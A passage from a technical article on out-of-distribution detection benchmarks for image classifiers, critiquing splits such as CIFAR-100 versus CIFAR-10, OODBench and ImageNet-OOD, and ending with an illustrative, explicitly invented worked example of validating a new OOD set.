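| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.931 | 0.997 |

For SVHN, the only added name was "number".

The two CIFAR directions have the same AUROC in the last column because the probabilities of the two lists sum to 1. Swapping the datasets therefore reverses both the scores and the labels, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. Once the detector has both lists, nothing distinguishes known from unknown, and the task is ordinary classification into two groups.

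A few labelled images of the unknown classes help even more. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of their fine-tuned transformer, using the CIFAR-100 training set and a few labelled images of each CIFAR-10 class. The AUROC was 0.987 with one image per class and 0.995 with ten.

This can be reasonable in practice, since the developers of a food app, for example, can guess that people will send selfies. But a deployed detector wouldn't have a benchmark's exact class list. Supplying that list gives an advantage similar to the one Zhang and colleagues criticise in methods that train or tune on OOD test images.

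Newer methods try to guess the names of the unknown classes. ODPC, described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses a language model to invent "peer classes" that are related to the known classes but not on the label list. The CLIP-based detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which also uses substitute texts, scored 0.842 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues found 0.695 without names and 0.947 with the correct names.

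### ImageNet and PASCAL VOC as lists of known classes

Researchers usually test CLIP-type detectors with the 1,000 ImageNet-1K class names as the known classes. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists the usual OOD sets as 10,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and all 5,640 images from Textures. The people who built these sets picked categories by hand to avoid ImageNet-1K's classes. They did not try to avoid what CLIP had trained on, and could hardly have done so without a full record of its training images.

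A smaller version uses the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC as ID and adds COCO and ImageNet-22K as OOD sets. Meza De la Jara and colleagues list these results for MCM with one version of CLIP. Each cell gives the FPR95, then the AUROC.

| OOD set | ImageNet-1K as ID | PASCAL VOC as ID |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7%, 0.946 | 10.5%, 0.979 |
| SUN | 37.4%, 0.926 | 30.5%, 0.943 |
| Places | 43.7%, 0.900 | 36.1%, 0.919 |
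| Textures | 57.3%, 0.862 | 53.2%, 0.918 |
| ImageNet-22K | – | 53.8%, 0.911 |
| COCO | – | 57.1%, 0.890 |

COCO is the hardest out-of-distribution set when VOC is the in-distribution set, probably because both show everyday scenes. CLIP has surely learned what a pizza looks like, but MCM compares a picture of one only with VOC's 20 class names, which don't include "pizza", so the score doesn't use what CLIP learned about pizzas in pretraining.

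Some of the unused information is in CLIP's earlier layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues average the MCM score over several layers, choosing the combination of layers whose scores on unlabelled ID images are most concentrated. With ImageNet-1K as ID, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. Most of the gain came from Textures, where FPR95 fell to 25.5%, but it rose to 45.6% on SUN.

### OODBench

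Models such as GPT-4o, which answer questions about images in free text, have no fixed list of classes, and their developers don't disclose all the training data. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *OODBench* that nobody can verify which classes are new to such a model. They therefore look for familiar classes in the kinds of picture where the model has probably learned them poorly. An object qualifies if it has little to do with the main subject of the photograph or appears in an unusual form.

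The researchers took labelled images from COCO, LVIS (which has finer classes) and the driving datasets nuScenes and Cityscapes. CLIP and another image–text model, BLIP-2, then scored how well each image matched the name of each object in it. A model flagged an object if its score was below 0.05 or if another class name scored higher. Objects that both models flagged form the hard set, and those that only one flagged form the simple set. The researchers checked samples by hand. Taken literally, the second rule flags all but one of the classes in any photograph that shows several, since only one name can score highest. A chair could therefore count as OOD just because it is beside a dog and "dog" scores higher.

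The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. For each object, one question asks whether the image contains it and another whether the image does *not* contain it, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. These are the accuracies of five of the ten models:

| Model | ID | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 11B | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
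| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures say little about the strongest current systems.

OODBench also differs from the other benchmarks in that it scores a model on recognising the object, whereas they score an OOD detector on rejecting it. Because the classes are familiar, the shift is closer to covariate than semantic, and the paper uses both terms.

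### Hard images and out-of-distribution images

Selecting images that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly will produce images that are hard for similar models. Lin and colleagues argue in three steps that the images are also OOD.

First, they examined 50 open models with published training data, all trained on COCO. They applied their selection rule to COCO's *training* images and checked whether any text that accompanied an image in a model's training data mentioned the selected object. For 49 of the 50 models, they estimated the share of such mentions at no more than 5%, even at the upper end of the margin of error. Second, they used the maximum mean discrepancy to show that objects selected from the training images and from the benchmark's validation images have nearly the same distribution. Third, they showed that accuracy falls about as much for GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data they couldn't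 inspect, as for two open models.

The first step establishes less than it seems to, because the models had trained on the same photographs, with texts that left out one of the objects. They had also trained on many other pictures of the same classes. An object's absence from one picture's text is a much weaker condition than the model never having seen that kind of object. The 50 models also come from only 14 listed families, whose members often share training data, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

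The third step is even weaker. Both reference models belong to the InternVL family, and GPT-4o's drop in accuracy differed from their average by 4.7 to 6.1 points, within a tolerance of 7.0. Even a perfect match wouldn't show why accuracy fell, because small or half-hidden objects would lower every model's accuracy whether or not similar pictures were in its training data.

Lin and colleagues anticipate the objection that their images are merely hard, not OOD. They used an object detector, YOLOv8, to collect 2,641 hard examples from COCO. Only 206 of these were among the 5,079 objects (about 4%) in OODBench's hard set for COCO. The two sets also affected models differently. Accuracy fell by 6 to 33 points on YOLO's hard examples and by 12 to 28 points on OODBench's, and the models that lost most on one set tended to lose less on the other. This is good evidence that an object detector and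 an image–text model have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that only one of the two kinds of difficulty is OOD.

Prompting Gemini to work through the question step by step raised its accuracy on OODBench's hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%. A prompt can't supply missing training data, so Gemini must already have been able to recognise many of the objects it had missed. OODBench is useful as a collection of failures that models share, but a low score on it is weak evidence that its images lie outside a model's training distribution.

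### Novelty to the model and novelty to the task

On one view, pretraining has invalidated the familiar splits as tests of novelty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail under a different kind of shift. If so, an AUROC of 0.96 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 shows that a transformer can tell horses from cattle after training on both, but not whether it can detect an animal absent from its training data.

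The opposing view is that these splits were always defined by the task. Bitterwolf and colleagues define OOD inputs as those unrelated to the ID task, so a classifier whose 100 classes don't include "horse" should reject a horse, even if its features encode horses. People do the task in the same way. Fort and colleagues sorted CIFAR images themselves, as a rough test of human performance, and reached an AUROC of about 0.96. They already knew what horses were, and nobody would call their result invalid for that reason.

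Methods can benefit unequally from the same pretrained network. In the results of Fort and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax score by less than 1 point on the smaller ResNet and by more than 7 points on the ViT pretrained without labels. Comparisons between methods are nevertheless often defended on the grounds that any unfair advantage is shared. *OpenPatch* (2023), which detects unknown 3D objects, makes this argument because all the methods it compares use the same pretrained network.

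The disagreement matters in practice only if detectors do worse on unknowns that are also new to the pretrained network. *OpenPatch* tested this by repeating the pretraining without any class that matched or resembled the test classes. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller amount of pretraining data. Removing an equal number of unrelated objects instead would have shown whether that explanation is right.

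*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) provides indirect evidence on photographs. With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution set, the strongest detectors on the hand-checked NINCO set used ImageNet-21K pretraining, while CLIP pretraining was often little better than training on ImageNet-1K alone. Among suitably trained ImageNet-21K models, higher pretraining accuracy went with a lower FPR95 (a rank correlation of −0.72). Both findings suggest that learning to distinguish many classes well matters more than training on many pictures. They don't show whether that skill carries over to classes the network never trained on.

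On present evidence, the second position is right about what the splits measure, and the first is right to question a claim that papers often add. A high score supports using a pretrained model to reject horses, selfies and house numbers. It doesn't support the claim that the same model will detect a newly discovered species or a product that didn't exist when its training data were collected. CIFAR-10 can't test that claim for a model trained on the web, because its ten classes are all everyday things.

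## How to check that a split is meaningful

Whoever builds a split has to specify which changes a detector should flag and which it should tolerate. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the detector was right to reject an image.

### What should count as out-of-distribution

Under the most common definition, only new classes count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Lu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defines the task as detecting test samples outside the training categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses a broader definition, under which any data from a different distribution than the training data are OOD. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, want a detector to flag the images that the deployed model can't classify correctly, whether the class is new or a familiar class looks unfamiliar.

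Suppose a classifier has trained on dogs and cats, but never on a picture with snow. The three definitions require these decisions:

| Image | Classifier's answer | Only new classes | Any shift | Model failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in snow | Dog | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Dog in snow | Cat | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Dog on grass, as in training | Cat | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Wolf on grass | Dog | Reject | Reject | Reject |

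The definitions agree only on the wolf. Suppose a detector gives two ordinary, correctly classified dogs scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the wolf 0.6 and the dog in snow 0.5. If only new classes count as OOD, the dog in snow is ID but scores below the wolf, so the AUROC is 2/3. If any shift counts as OOD, the dog in snow is OOD too, and the AUROC is 1. If only inputs that the classifier gets wrong count as OOD, the AUROC is 2/3 when it recognises the dog in snow and 1 when it doesn't.

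Averly and Chao's definition fits the safety motive best, since a warning about a correctly classified dog has no safety benefit. But which images count as OOD then depends on the classifier, so detectors on two different classifiers don't get the same test. Someone who wants to collect new classes for later training needs the first definition, because a misclassified dog is not a new class.

### Appearance and class in ImageNet-OOD

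Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD to test whether detectors respond to new classes or to new appearances. They took all its images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, and removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in WordNet. They also removed everything under "organism", where WordNet's tree is inconsistent.

A classifier may also learn broader categories than its labels. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably an unusual-looking member of a known class. Yang and colleagues therefore widened each known class as far as they could without merging it with another, and excluded anything that fell inside the widened classes from their OOD set. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images, which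 left 31,807 images. The resulting set limits covariate shift better than most OOD sets do, but it has no animal or plant classes, so it can't test whether a detector flags a new species.

The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. OpenImage-O is an older hand-checked set from a different source. In the sketch column, the ID images are sketches of known classes, and the OOD images still come from ImageNet-OOD. The last column uses the failure definition, so misclassified ImageNet-1K images also count as OOD.

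| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, sketches as ID | ImageNet-OOD, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| MaxLogit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| Max-Cosine (angle between features and class weights) | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B (discards the weaker features) | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
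| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the softmax score by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it falls slightly behind, and no score beats softmax by as much as 1 point. (The paper gives the largest gain as 0.7 points, but its figures for Max-Cosine make it 0.9.) In the sketch column, every score is below chance, so detectors usually rate a sketch of a known object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one, though the softmax score does this least often.

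MaxLogit's small gain comes from giving higher scores to ImageNet-1K images that the classifier gets wrong. It ranks the new classes almost exactly as the softmax score does. Accepting the misclassified images counts as a success under the first definition, because they are ID, but as a mistake under the failure definition, where MaxLogit falls 2.8 points behind the softmax score.

Two smaller experiments support this. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. ViM scored the photograph above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom but above only 61.6% afterwards, while the softmax score still ranked it above 95.3%. The researchers also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but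 the detectors flagged blurred images as OOD and rated noisy ones as more ID than ordinary photographs. Anyone can repeat this test on a new split, and an AUROC far from 0.5 means appearance alone separates the two groups.

The poor results for distance scores may not carry over to other networks, since all 13 tested were convolutional. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose OOD images come from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis-type score was best for six of eight supervised networks. Its lead over the runner-up was small, at 2.1 points for a ResNet-50.

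### Measuring how far apart two datasets are

A number for the similarity of two datasets would make "near" and "far" less a matter of opinion. Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose the confusion log probability (CLP). It requires several classifiers trained on the labelled classes of both datasets together. With M classifiers, the average probability that they give class k for image x is

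c_k(x) = (p_1(k | x) + … + p_M(k | x)) / M

For a set D of |D| OOD test images, the measure is

CLP = log( (1/|D|) Σ over x in D of Σ over ID classes k of c_k(x) )

If four OOD images receive total probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.02 and 0 for the ID classes, the average is 0.08 and the CLP is log 0.08 ≈ −2.5. Values near 0 mean that even classifiers with all the labels confuse the two datasets, while very negative values mean that they rarely do.

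The measure needs labels for the OOD classes, which a collection of miscellaneous unknown images may lack. Resizing artifacts can also distort it, as they can distort the benchmarks it is used to evaluate. If one dataset has these artifacts, the classifiers can use them to tell the datasets apart, and the CLP will be very low even if the classes are closely related. Because the CLP is an average, a set with a few near-duplicates of known classes and many plainly different images can have the same CLP as a set of moderately similar images.

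Similarity in an embedding space needs no OOD labels. A network g, preferably trained on neither dataset, converts each image to features, and the distance of an OOD image x from the ID images x_1, …, x_n is

d(x) = min over i of ‖g(x) − g(x_i)‖

Yang and colleagues computed such distances with a network trained without labels on PASS, a separate collection of photographs. They divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in forms such as paintings and toys, into 100 groups each by distance from ImageNet-1K. More distant groups were easier to detect. But at equal distances, ViM, the energy score and ReAct, which caps unusually large features, detected ImageNet-R more easily than ImageNet-OOD. The distance therefore reflects differences in both style and class, and two splits with the same average distance can test different abilities. The distance also depends on g, since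 a striped cat and a plain one will be close together in a network that ignores texture but not in one that uses it.

### Whether a ranking holds up

If the best detector changes from one pair to the next, even a well-built pair supports only a narrow conclusion. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared common detectors on 16 pairs in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN as ID. They used the same kind of network throughout and tuned nothing on OOD images. The table shows on how many pairs one method had a higher AUROC than another.

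| Comparison | All ID training data | 10% of ID training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats maximum softmax probability | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis distance beats maximum softmax probability | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis distance beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No method won everywhere. With all the data there is still a rough order, and a method that wins on 14 pairs out of 16 is unlikely to have done so by chance. The second column is stronger evidence against a stable ranking, because the order of ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance reverses when only the amount of training data changes. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images.

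They also constructed two small datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals don't depend on details of the code. In one, the unknown points lie far from both the known points and the boundary between the known classes. A linear classifier is extremely confident there, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the unknown points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray known points. The softmax score then has an AUROC of 1 and the distance score only 0.325, so which detector is better depends on where the unknown points lie.

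The network's random seed can matter as much as the choice of dataset. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.31 points. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance differed by 50 points between the best and worst networks, and the method could rank first or last of seven depending on the seed. With CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance varied by 21.5 points. Scores based on logits varied less.

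MaxLogit's AUROC on SVHN also ranged from 0.701 to 0.890 across three public versions of "ResNet" for CIFAR-10, although their accuracies were all between 92.9% and 94.5%. Stopping the training a few epochs earlier or later could change the ranking on SVHN too. The sample of SVHN test images hardly mattered, so training more networks is a better use of effort than adding test images from the same dataset.

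Szyc and colleagues compare these swings with the leads in the first version of OpenOOD, where the best detector beats the second best by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Most of their ResNet experiments used a 152-layer network, far deeper than the one OpenOOD usually uses, so swings of 50 points may be unusual. Even so, a lead of 0.1 points measured on a single network doesn't show that one detector is better.

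Detection results also depend on the training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. Many detectors that work well after ordinary training do worse after other kinds, and a network's classification accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well detectors work on it.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

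Even when a split passes every check so far, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for detecting OOD images. A distance score measures whether an image's features are unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is uncertain between known labels, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

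They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the unknown class. The network didn't need to learn features that separate cats from dogs, and the features of the two classes overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a related theoretical result for classifiers trained on a single domain, such as one kind of medical image. Under their assumptions, the classifier discards all information about the domain itself, so it can fail to detect even an image from a completely different domain.

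To measure how well a network's features could separate ID from OOD images at best, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both. Even with the largest network they tried, a transformer pretrained on a huge set of web images, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better, but it is a reasonable estimate of the error that the features make unavoidable.

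Real detectors do worse than this classifier because they lack information about which features matter. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, finding those directions required OOD images, and directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Balachandran measured the same gap in 19 settings without leaked classes. A linear classifier with OOD labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

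The softmax score separates ID images that show several known objects from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also report that such scores do no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those images show zebras, a known class.

Their criticism extends to models of probability density. The best possible score would rank images by the ratio

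r(x) = p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and a model of p(x | ID) supplies only half of it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Using the true ID density as the score gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, which places the ID data far to the left of where they are, ranks points from left to right and gets 0.921, the best possible result. The example has another side, though. If the OOD data had mean −2 instead, the accurate model would still get 0.855 and the wrong one would get 0.079. When nobody knows where the unknowns will be, the accurate model is the sensible choice.

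Adding an "anything else" class to a classifier helped it recognise only some unknown objects in a test by Li and colleagues. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of everything else were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%, so the classifier got worse at handling changes that it should tolerate.

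The best reply is to define the detector's job as catching the model's mistakes, as Averly and Chao propose. A classifier's low confidence is then directly relevant, and the softmax score was the best at catching mistakes on ImageNet-OOD. Low confidence is also reasonable for a photograph that shows both a dog and a chair if the classifier may give only one answer. This reply doesn't help with the dogs that a classifier confidently labels as cats, which are failures under any definition.

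Pretraining on many classes also generally improves detection, as Li and colleagues partly grant. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several earlier impossibility results no longer hold if the amount of data needed may depend on the case at hand. Detection is therefore possible in principle under certain conditions, but the paper doesn't show that a classifier's features meet them. Li and colleagues are right that ID training alone can't guarantee detection of new classes. The scores may still be useful, but each use needs evidence that they work on the kinds of unknown that matter there.

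### Checking a new OOD set for CIFAR-10

Suppose a team wants to test CIFAR-10 detectors on photographs of cows, sheep, goats and pigs, with 1,000 of each from a web collection of farm pictures. (The results below are invented to show how to read them.)

Before running any detector, the team writes down that a cow should raise an alarm and a horse on the same farm should not. To test this, the team also collects 1,000 farm photographs of horses, dogs and cats as covariate-shifted ID images. If a detector rejects the farm horses as often as the cows, it is detecting the new photo collection rather than the new animals.

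The team next checks whether the farm pictures contain CIFAR-10 classes, such as a sheepdog or a truck behind the cows. It inspects 300 randomly chosen images. If none shows a CIFAR-10 class, contamination is probably below 1%, because at 1% a clean sample of 300 would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The full set could still contain a few such images. If 15 of the 300 show a known class, the team should go through all 4,000. It should also confirm that the classifier never trained on the four new classes, and report it if a pretrained network probably did.

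The team then uses average brightness and compressed file size as detectors. It tries both the raw value of each and its distance from the CIFAR-10 average, because a set of very dark and very bright images could have an ordinary average. With 10,000 ID and 4,000 OOD images, chance alone moves the AUROC only about 0.01 either side of 0.5. If brightness gets 0.53 and file size gets 0.86, brightness alone can't explain a high score, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.86 may have recognised only smoothness. Running detectors on an untrained network covers more cues at once, though not every cue a network could learn to use.

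File size may differ because of how the team prepared the images, so the team goes back to the original photographs. It prepares them all, including the farm horses, in the same way: cropping each one around the animal, averaging pixels while shrinking it to 32 × 32 and saving it in the same format. If the AUROC of file size falls from 0.86 to 0.58, preparation caused most of the difference. If it stays at 0.86, the scenes themselves are smoother, and the team needs busier photographs. Comparing cows with farm horses is the stricter test because both come from the same source and have gone through the same steps. A detector that separates them can't be relying on the camera or file format, though it might still rely on the scenery if horses and cows stand in different fields.

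The remaining doubts concern luck. The team adds CIFAR-100 and SVHN as further OOD sets, which can reveal a detector that suits only farm animals. It also trains five networks with different seeds and runs both of its candidate detectors on each. On the farm set, the AUROCs are:

| Seed | Detector A | Detector B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
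| 3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Detector A leads by 0.016 on average. Comparing the two on the same networks removes the variation they share, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is still about 0.021, so the lead could be due to the seeds. Training only the fourth network would have shown a lead of 0.03.

Szyc and colleagues recommend averaging over such factors and reporting them. For this split, that means giving the mean and range for each OOD set separately, along with the exact network, training recipe and stopping rule. The share of farm horses each detector rejects should appear next to the AUROC. If detector A is clearly ahead across more seeds, that would rule out a lucky seed as the explanation for this network and recipe, but another architecture would need its own runs.
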